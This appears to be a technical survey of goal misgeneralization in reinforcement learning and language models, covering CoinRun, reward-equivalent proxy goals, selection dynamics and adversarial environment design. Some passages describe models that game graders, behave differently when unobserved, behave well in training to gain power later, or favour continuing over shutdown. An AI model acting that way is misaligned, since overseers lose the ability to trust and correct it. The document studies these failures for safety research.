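# Adversarial and targeted training against harmful goals that earn the same reward as the intended one

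## How a system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend, even though every reward it received in training was correct. This can happen because rewards depend on behaviour, and two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. Nobody can then tell from the rewards which goal the system has learned. The difference shows only in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, and by then people may be relying on the system.

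### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the clean demonstrations come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by trial and feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as giving positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent (the system in training) acts in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a conversation with a user. Its policy is the rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In modern agents the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The overseer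 is whoever or whatever gives the reward, such as a line of game code, a person who compares two answers, or a second model that stands in for that person.

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. REINFORCE, one of the basic training algorithms, lets the agent play through an episode and records each action along with the return that followed it, meaning the sum of rewards from that point on (later rewards usually count for a little less). It then changes the parameters by

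Δθ = α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s, θ) for the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, G for the return, and α for a small step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last factor makes action a more probable in situation s. The update moves them in that direction when the return is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. Over many episodes, this makes actions that go with high returns more likely and actions that go with low returns less likely, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains.

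The formula represents success only through G, a single number. If an agent runs to the right and reaches a coin, G is the same whether the network was responding to the coin or to the direction. The update strengthens whatever in the network produced the run.

The training distribution is the range of situations used in training and how often each occurs. Deployment is the stage when developers make the system available for its intended use. Deployed systems regularly encounter situations outside the training distribution, which are called off-distribution.

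### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any reward. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

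The reward here is correct, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But running to the right-hand end earns the same 10 points as getting the coin in all 100,000 levels. Getting the coin is the intended goal, while running to the right-hand end is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to similar behaviour in training but not everywhere.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random reachable places in new levels. The agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing case, a situation where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. The training levels included no such cases. The agent learned robust skills from the many varied levels, as the game's designers intended, but varying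 the obstacles gave it no information about whether the coin was the goal.

An agent moving right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would collect it. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, which suggests that the coin still had a weak influence on it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the coin had almost no influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

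The agent settles on the direction rather than the coin because the direction is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or gives the agent something to aim at more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for the number of their descendants, although humans mostly care about food and love. The comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence about neural networks.

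### Following a partner into penalties

The CoinRun case was constructed deliberately, but *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes one that was found by accident. Researchers at DeepMind had trained an agent to learn from others. It moved through a three-dimensional landscape full of obstacles and had to visit a set of coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. It received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. For part of the time, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order, and continue alone once the bot had gone.

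After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent receives its past rewards as part of its input, so it had evidence that something was wrong. An agent with the intended goal would have started to explore after the first penalty.

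Training also included a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner more prominent to the network than the reward alone would have. This complicates the example, although following itself was never rewarded. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers designed many of the known examples to show the effect, so these examples provide little evidence of how common such failures are.

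### Wrong rewards and plain incompetence

A system can also go wrong because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers call this reward misspecification, or specification gaming when the system exploits the flaw. OpenAI's April 2026 post *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless instance. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. One cause was the training for a "Nerdy" personality, in which OpenAI unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors containing these creatures. The models did what they were rewarded for, so the remedy in such a case is to fix the reward. That remedy does not apply to CoinRun, where the reward is already correct.

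A practical way to distinguish a misspecified reward from a wrongly learned goal is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. The behaviour scores well if the reward was misspecified, but the CoinRun agent's behaviour scores badly because its reward was correct.

This test can be hard to apply when humans give the rewards. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings of its answers, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, even though its training was partly meant to make it harmless. If the raters would have preferred a refusal, this is goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated the advice highly. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues did not settle whether this was goal misgeneralization.

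A system can also fail to generalize because it is incompetent in the new situation. When the DeepMind researchers turned the sphere-hunting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and no goal explains its behavior. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires and uses them for something else. They also point out that the incompetent agent does less harm. Standing still or wandering at random usually leaves the score around 0 or 1, whereas an agent that skillfully follows a wrong sphere order scores far below zero. Langosco and colleagues likewise argue that an advanced system with a wrong goal could use all its capabilities to reach states far worse than any accident would produce.

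### What "goal" means here

Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if, in a given setting, the system performs the corresponding task well without further training. Under this definition, the system need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, as it is with both goals in the CoinRun training levels. A goal in this sense is a description of behaviour, and it is useful for predicting what the system will do in untested situations.

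CoinRun shows why this caution is needed. The agent might have been heading right, or it might have been heading for the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. The training algorithm also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. They were highest just before the wall, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from them would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

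The stronger evidence that goals predict behaviour comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes, each to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, and trained some of them to reach a second kind of object in a later stage. Then they put the agents in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes no agent had seen in training, and recorded which object each agent went to first. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, but their choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, as in a chess ranking, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would favour in pairs left out of the calculation. The predictions were right about 90% of the time. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for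 features that played no part in the second goal.

These are small networks in toy mazes, with a single architecture and training algorithm, so the figure may not carry over to large models. A coherent preference may also be one that a designer would not guess. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, favouring colour over shape. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes generally gave more weight to shape. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history, but only after fitting a model to the behaviour of many similar agents.

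### The same problem in language models

The same problem arises with language models, though the competing goals are harder to picture. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in its training data is right, the system may learn to report either whether the code works or what a human engineer would say about it. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ when someone submits code written to fool the engineer.

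The grading process can itself become the proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studies models that act on what they believe the grader rewards. In one example, a late training version of a model was asked for a random odd number, but it answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. Such a model can look identical to a well-behaved one under observation. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader would not solve the problem, because the model might act differently when it isn't graded or when the grade has no consequences.

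### Four ways to act against a proxy goal

Four training methods are meant to make harmful proxy goals earn less reward than the intended goal. The first varies the training environments, so that the coin is not always at the end. The variation can be random, or a program can pick the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the second approach more robust. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the system behaves badly, then train the system on those inputs. Relaxed adversarial training uses descriptions of situations that nobody can stage during training. In process supervision, the overseer grades the steps the system takes to reach a result, whereas ordinary training often grades only the result.

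Adversarial and targeted training both have to overcome the same obstacle. As long as a proxy goal earns full reward in every training case, its return G is as high as the intended goal's, so the reward provides no basis for weakening the proxy.

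## When two goals earn the same reward, and what separates them

Two goals are reward-equivalent if competently pursuing either one earns the same expected reward under a given training distribution and grading method. In CoinRun, fetching the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward only because of where the coin lay in the training levels and what earned points. Changing the distribution or the grading can make the rewards differ.

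Moving the coin changes the distribution. Changing the grading can also separate two goals. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the overseer runs ten tests on it. A model that aims to write a working program gets full marks, and so does one that aims only to pass those ten tests and stores the ten answers. An overseer who also reads the code would mark down the stored answers, even though the tests are the same.

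### Harmless ties and dangerous ones

Some ties are harmless because both goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout the environment, so nobody needs to know which one an agent has learned. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies the same, the simplest being to double every reward. Ties are dangerous when they hold in the training situations but not elsewhere.

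A great many goals can earn the same training reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) divides an environment's states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. Its "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was the best one available in each visited state. Both CoinRun goals belong to this set. No training reward depends on the unvisited states, so reshuffling their values produces another goal that fits the training record just as well.

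Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to prove a result about shutdown. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on to other states, n of which it could visit repeatedly. Under a goal that favours shutdown, shutdown must have a higher value than any of the n repeatable states, even though it happens only once. Swapping its value with that of a repeatable state gives a goal that favours carrying on, and there are n such swaps. Goals that favour carrying on therefore outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to one. The proof assumes that no reward is negative, that the agent cares about later rewards nearly as much as immediate ones, and that it cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Because the result only counts goals, it predicts what an agent will do only if training picks a compatible goal at random. Krakovna and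 Kramar assume this for simplicity, but the CoinRun agent's preference for the easier feature suggests that training does not pick goals at random.

Ordinary testing will not expose a dangerous tie between a harmful goal and the intended one, because developers usually test a model on fresh cases from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem for machine learning in general. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. The paper documents such models behaving very differently in deployment, in fields from medical imaging to genomics.

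Ties can also be approximate. Let D be the average reward for pursuing the intended goal minus the average reward for pursuing the proxy. If distinguishing cases make up a share p of training and the proxy loses s points in each of them on average, then

D = p · s

Exact equivalence means D is zero. If pursuing the intended goal earns the maximum reward in every case, a proxy cannot offset a loss in one case with a gain in another, so D is zero only if the proxy also earns the maximum in every case that occurs. Approximate equivalence means D is small but above zero. The training signal then favours the intended goal, though perhaps too weakly to matter before training ends.

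### The mouse and the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* precisely defines the cases in which two goals that otherwise earn the same reward earn different rewards. In its running example, a mouse in a maze earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is to go to that corner.

For a given maze, let V(π) be the expected reward of a policy π for reaching the cheese, and let U(π) be its expected reward if the reward were instead for reaching the corner. The maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes U also maximizes V. It is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that maximizes U has a V more than C below the maximum. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

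A maze can be non-distinguishing even when the two goals lead to visibly different behavior, because the definition depends only on reward. Suppose the cheese lies in the only corridor to the corner. A mouse seeking the cheese may stop there, while a mouse heading for the corner picks up the cheese as early as any mouse could and continues to the corner. The mouse heading for the corner loses no reward, so training has nothing to correct.

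Now suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese. The maze counts as distinguishing, since a mouse that heads for the corner might take the other route and miss the cheese. But a distinguishing maze doesn't guarantee a loss, because a particular mouse may always take the route with the cheese and so lose no reward by having the wrong goal.

In a similar example from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a model trained to collect gold coins learns to collect round gold objects. If some training environments contain round gold objects that are not coins, the model loses reward by going after them. If none do, pursuing this goal earns the maximum reward, even though the same reward process would penalize the model for going after such objects if they appeared.

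### A model of selection

Once D is above zero, training favours the intended goal. How strongly it does so is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Given a prompt x, the model produces an answer y with probability

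π_w(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x), where w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j)

Each π_i is a component policy, and w_i is its weight, which can be read as the probability that the model answers as that policy would. The formula on the right, called softmax, turns the adjustable scores η_i into positive weights that add up to 1. Training changes the scores but not the component policies.

Each policy has an average reward r_i on the training prompts, so the whole mixture earns R̄ = Σ w_i r_i. Barzdukas and colleagues let the scores climb the slope of R̄ continuously, which is a smooth and noise-free version of the REINFORCE update. Each score then changes at the rate

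dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

A policy's score rises if the policy earns more reward than the mixture does on average, and falls if it earns less. The factor w_i makes the scores of rare policies change slowly, since the model seldom tries them. The equation does not include what a policy would do on prompts outside training.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about this process, assuming the policies do not all earn the same reward. First, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum shrinks towards zero. Second, if two policies tie for the maximum but start with different weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing. Earlier work on softmax training already implied the first result, but the second is, as far as they know, new.

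The lead grows even though the tied policies earn the same reward. The proof uses the quantities v_i = exp(−η_i), which fall as scores rise. For two tied policies, the difference c between their v's stays constant, and the ratio of the leader's weight to the other's is 1 + c/v, where v is the leader's. As long as some weaker policy still lowers the average, the leader's v keeps falling and the ratio rises. An intended goal can therefore fall further behind a tied proxy while training eliminates a weaker policy.

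This part of the result is more fragile than the shrinking of weaker policies. It disappears under natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects for the way softmax distorts the steps, and tied policies keep their original odds. Even in the basic version, Barzdukas and colleagues could not settle whether the leader eventually takes all the weight. But Brown and Young saw a comparable effect in their maze agents, which are ordinary networks with no built-in mixture. When both training stages rewarded objects with a shared feature, agents came to value that feature more and developed less preference for whatever was new in the second stage.

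### How long it takes to lose

With only two policies, the equation has an exact solution. The following derivation applies the model of Barzdukas and colleagues to a mixture of the intended goal, with weight w₁, and a proxy, with weight w₂. Let L = ln(w₁/w₂) be the log-odds in favour of the intended goal. The intended goal's score rises at the rate w₁w₂D and the proxy's score falls at the same rate, so

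dL/dt = 2 · w₁ · w₂ · D

With even starting odds, this gives L + sinh L = D · t. When the intended goal has 99% of the weight, L is ln 99, or about 4.6, and the left-hand side is 54.09, so reaching that weight takes a time of about 54/D. If the intended goal starts with a weight of one in a thousand, it needs about 506/D just to reach even odds.

| Reward gap D | Time from 50% to 99% | Time from 0.1% to 50% |
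|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 541 | 5,064 |
| 0.01 | 5,409 | 50,641 |
| 0 | never | never |

Time here is in the model's own units, which do not convert into training steps, but the proportions are informative. If the proxy loses a full point in one maze out of a hundred, D is 0.01. If it does so in one maze out of a thousand, selection takes ten times as long. Because real training runs end, a small enough gap has much the same result as no gap. Starting from even odds, natural gradient ascent would cut the time to 4.6/D, roughly a twelfth, but it too would make no progress when D is zero.

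The right-hand column shows a separate difficulty. If the model almost never acts on the intended goal, training strengthens that goal very slowly, even when the reward clearly favours it, because the model rarely produces the behaviour that would earn the extra reward.

### Planted policies in language models

Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models that behave like these mixtures. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before easy multiple-choice questions and wrote example answers from two characters, who each give their name. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 such examples, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

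The next stage, reinforcement learning on 480 questions all labelled A, rewarded correct answers but not the choice of name. The model took the name Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labelled B. The questions were the same under both labels, and the original Gemma model had scored about 65% on them, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. When trained on questions labelled B instead, the model took the name Bob, and its accuracy on questions labelled A fell to zero.

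If the model goes from being Alice half the time to being Alice every time, its accuracy on label A should double. It rose by less because Barzdukas and colleagues tested only the model's single most likely answer to each question, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. When they sampled answers at random in preliminary runs, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern also held in larger models and without the artificial labels. Gemma 3 27B went from 46% to 92% on the trained label and from 44% to zero on the other. Another version used science questions and reading-comprehension questions as the two kinds of task, without labels. Training on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on the science questions from 37% to zero.

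In a third version, the characters had no names and reasoned in different languages. The one that reasoned in Chinese answered questions labelled B and refused those labelled A. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct final answers to questions labelled B. The model then reasoned in Chinese on 95% of questions labelled A, up from 40%, and its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

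A larger test with six labels shows how a tie depends on the training distribution. It used twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. Ten of the twenty answer questions labelled A, so training on A alone would leave ten policies tied. Adding D would cut the number to four, and adding F as well would leave one. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on A, D and F, and that one policy became dominant. The model scored about 60% on those three labels and zero on the rest.

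The last test covers developers who keep retraining a model on recent tasks. Questions were labelled by year, and each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The model mostly used the 2024 cutoff at first. After training on questions labelled 2025, it used the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and after a further round on 2026, it used the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Each round taught the model to answer questions from the year it was trained on, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

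In the first of these rounds, the policies with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs earned the same reward because both answer 2025 questions. The policy with the 2025 cutoff won, having had three times as many examples in the initial training data. This fits the theory but is weak evidence that the lead grows, because a constant three-to-one ratio would already have given that policy 75%.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted every policy in these experiments, and most of the labels were artificial. They present the results as proof that such failures can happen and do not estimate how often they do. The mixtures also lacked the policy a developer would want, which answers every question. None of the model's three policies answered 2027 questions, so the model could not have learned to do so by selection alone. The tests therefore show that reward can promote a policy that fails elsewhere, but they do not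 show that reward favors a proxy over the intended goal when the model starts with both.

### Whether real models work this way

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reaches a similar view of language models by a different route. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out one of them and refines it. This refinement differs from the mixture model, in which components never change.

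*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, gives a more general account that includes Barzdukas and colleagues' mechanism as a special case. It treats an AI model as a collection of patterns of computation, each of which gains or loses influence according to the behaviour it causes. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that very different motivations can earn the maximum reward. A model might seek reward for its own sake, behave well in training in order to gain power after deployment, or have a set of narrow drives that each earn reward in some part of training. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges a large omission. An AI's own reflection might change its motivations, and this could matter more than selection does.

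The assumption of fixed components is easier to test. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how often various models produced a certain film quotation, then trained them with a reward only for the complete quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.3% reached only 0.7%, and models that never produced it never learned it. With an all-or-nothing reward like this, training mostly strengthens what a model already does.

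One model solved a certain competition mathematics problem in about 4% of attempts. Reward for the right final answer raised this to 10%, and when Clay and colleagues also gave credit for intermediate steps, it reached 92%. Some of the successful solutions combined steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. Reward can therefore build new behaviour if it is detailed enough, so the assumption of fixed components fails in this case. However, Clay and colleagues studied a single problem with a known answer and could list the useful steps in advance, whereas a developer who wants a model to acquire the right goal has no such list.

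Partial credit would not have fixed the Alice and Bob model either. Alice already earned full marks on every question labelled A, so scoring those answers more finely would not have favoured a policy that also answers questions labelled B.

### Three conditions for a harmful goal to lose

Training removes a harmful proxy goal only if the model encounters a case where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior, the overseer grades the behavior correctly, and the resulting update changes the goal itself instead of just narrowing the circumstances in which the model acts on it.

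A distinguishing case is needed because D = p · s, which is zero whenever p is zero. Varying the environments and searching for inputs on which the system fails can both raise p. Relaxed adversarial training is meant for cases where p has to stay at zero, such as a real opportunity to seize control of a company's servers.

Correct grading matters because r_i in the mixture model is the reward that the overseer actually gives. If the overseer prefers the proxy's behaviour in a distinguishing case, D becomes negative, and finding more such cases makes the intended goal lose faster. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding model graded by tests, some of which are faulty. A model that aims to pass only the correct tests earns less than one that also passes the faulty ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that developers can train on distinguishing mazes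 once they find them and that the reward there is reliable, but acknowledges that in practice rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

Process supervision grades the steps a model takes, so it can separate two goals that lead to the same result by different steps. This requires no new situations, but the overseer must be able to recognize a bad step.

The hardest condition to check is that the update removes the goal. In the mixture model, a policy that loses in training disappears on every prompt, because each policy has a single weight for all prompts. But another policy may behave the same way except in the cases that training penalized. In the year test, training penalized refusals on 2025 questions, and the model moved to a policy that refuses from 2026 onwards. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the gold coin example. He finds it plausible that if a model loses reward for collecting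 round gold things that are not coins, the easiest correction is to make it collect coins.

When a model is trained on a case where the harmful goal and the intended one earn different rewards, it may adopt the intended goal or only narrow the harmful one to fit that case. Which happens depends on what alternative goals the model already has or can readily form. The reward doesn't determine the outcome, because a sufficiently narrowed goal also earns full reward on every case used so far. Another case is then needed to distinguish this new goal from the intended one. A method that supplies well-graded distinguishing cases may therefore have to keep supplying them, and a good score on the latest batch is weak evidence that the harmful goal is gone.

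## Varying the training environments, at random or by an adversary

The most direct way to supply cases that distinguish the intended goal from a harmful one is to vary the situations an agent trains in. Researchers first did this, either at random or with a program that picks the situations, to help agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They later tested whether it also prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal.

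### Domain randomization

Random variation like this is called domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a robot's vision system on simulated pictures. Simulated pictures differ from camera pictures in lighting, texture and noise, so a network trained on a single simulated scene can learn to rely on details that the real world lacks. Tobin and colleagues varied the simulator so much that the network might treat the real world as another variation. They did not try to make the simulator realistic.

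Tobin and colleagues trained a network to predict an object's position from simulated pictures, correcting it with the true position. For each picture, a program placed the object on a table with up to ten distracting objects. It then randomized the texture of every surface, the lighting and the image noise, and slightly varied the camera's position and angle. The researchers tested the network on 480 webcam photographs of real objects, without any further training. Its predictions were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

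Because the textures were random, colour never helped to identify the object, so the network had to use size and shape. Randomly placing the coin in CoinRun similarly stops the right-hand end of the level from being a reliable guide to reward. But randomization only breaks regularities in the features it varies. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height, so training didn't require their network to handle other heights.

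The same procedure works for agents. A program draws a level, which is a complete choice of everything that can vary, such as the walls of a maze and the position of the cheese. The agent plays the level, the training algorithm updates the agent, and the program draws another level from the same distribution. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the aim as the highest average reward over all these environments. Each level therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs, which becomes a problem when the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a harmful one are rare.

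### How much random variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents in CoinRun, varying how often the coin lay at a random reachable place instead of at the far right. With random placement in 2% of training levels, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test levels, even though running to the right still earned full reward in the other 98% of training levels. More frequent random placement reduced this failure further.

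The new positions also have to differ enough from the old one. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents in mazes where the cheese lay within a region around the top right corner, widening this region from one training run to the next. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. When the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so searching near the corner, a slightly different wrong goal, loses little reward.

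The timing of the variation may also matter. Brown and Young trained agents in two successive stages, rewarding a different object in each. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agents ended up preferring. Distinguishing levels might therefore have less effect if they are introduced after an agent has formed a preference, although Brown and Young changed only the rewarded object and did not test adding such levels late in training.

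### Choosing levels by regret

Most randomly varied levels present situations that the agent already handles well. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed letting a program choose the levels based on the agent's performance. The designers specify only what can vary, and the program, called the adversary, searches for settings that expose the agent's weaknesses.

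The adversary could simply pick the levels where the agent earns least, but then it can succeed by walling off the goal so that no agent could earn anything. Dennis and colleagues therefore have it maximize regret, the shortfall of the agent's expected reward from the best achievable in the same level. For a policy π and a level θ,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. For the mouse that heads for the top left corner and ignores the cheese, regret depends on the level as follows, if reaching the cheese earns 1 and we disregard the small discount for taking longer.

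| Level | Best achievable reward | Reward for this mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, off the mouse's route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes reward does equally well by displacing the cheese or walling it off, until the mouse learns to fetch displaced cheese. After that, only walling off the cheese keeps the mouse's reward at zero. An adversary that maximizes regret has to displace the cheese, which produces a distinguishing level.

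*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, confirms that this difference matters in practice. In most runs with adversaries that minimize reward, about 80% of the levels the adversaries stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained with these adversaries performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

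Calculating regret requires the best achievable reward, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, the adversary creates a level and both agents play it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the main agent's average score. Training rewards the adversary and the second agent for increasing this difference and the main agent for reducing it. If the level is unsolvable, both agents score the same, so the adversary gains nothing. As the main agent masters easy levels, the adversary has to find harder ones that the second agent can still solve.

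Dennis and colleagues designed PAIRED to build skills, and it may be weaker against wrong goals. If both agents learn to run to the right, both will miss a coin that has been moved. Their scores will then be about equal, so the estimated regret will be close to zero in the level that should expose the problem.

### Two theorems about rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the two training objectives mathematically. They assume that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing by a margin C, while the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the distinguishing share rises to β. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because real training never finds a perfect policy, they allow an optimization error ε and ask which policies come within ε of the training objective's best value.

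Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution, as domain randomization does. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the maximum average reward in training but pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment. That policy's average reward in deployment is more than βC below the best achievable.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the allowed error.

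Suppose 2% of the training mazes have displaced cheese and the error tolerance is 5%. A mouse that ignores the cheese and never meets it by accident earns a reward of 1 in 98% of the mazes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.98, which is within 5% of the best possible average of 1, so it counts as near-optimal. If 90% of the mazes in deployment have displaced cheese, the same mouse averages only 0.1.

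The theorem shows that ordinary training permits this outcome, not that it will happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of their analysis any tendency of the network to learn one goal rather than another. The CoinRun agents did well when 2% of training levels were altered, so a small share of altered levels does not always lead to the wrong goal.

Their second theorem concerns training that minimizes the agent's worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best achievable, whatever the values of α and β. The adversary may choose any distribution of levels within the set the designers specified, and the levels in deployment must come from the same set.

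The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. Some policy then acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution.

With the same 5% tolerance, the mouse that ignores the cheese no longer qualifies, because an adversary can give it only mazes with displaced cheese, where its regret is 1. The adversary can do this even though such mazes make up only 2% of the original distribution.

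Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best achievable reward under every distribution of levels must have worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible. A designer who wants protection against all changes in that distribution therefore needs a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret, although other training methods might also happen to find one.

The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect. If it finds levels whose regret is up to 0.1 below the worst case, a tolerance of 0.05 guarantees only that the agent comes within 0.15 of the best achievable reward.

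Training to minimize worst-case regret also becomes weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, and the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. Whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret over these two levels is at least 0.5. Training that minimizes only worst-case regret then does not push the agent to reduce a regret of 0.4 in some other level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective so that training continues to reduce regret in those other levels.

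### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the predictions in three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid. In each game, they mixed distinguishing levels into the training distribution at shares from 0.001% to 10%, and ran comparisons at 0% and 100%.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
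| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

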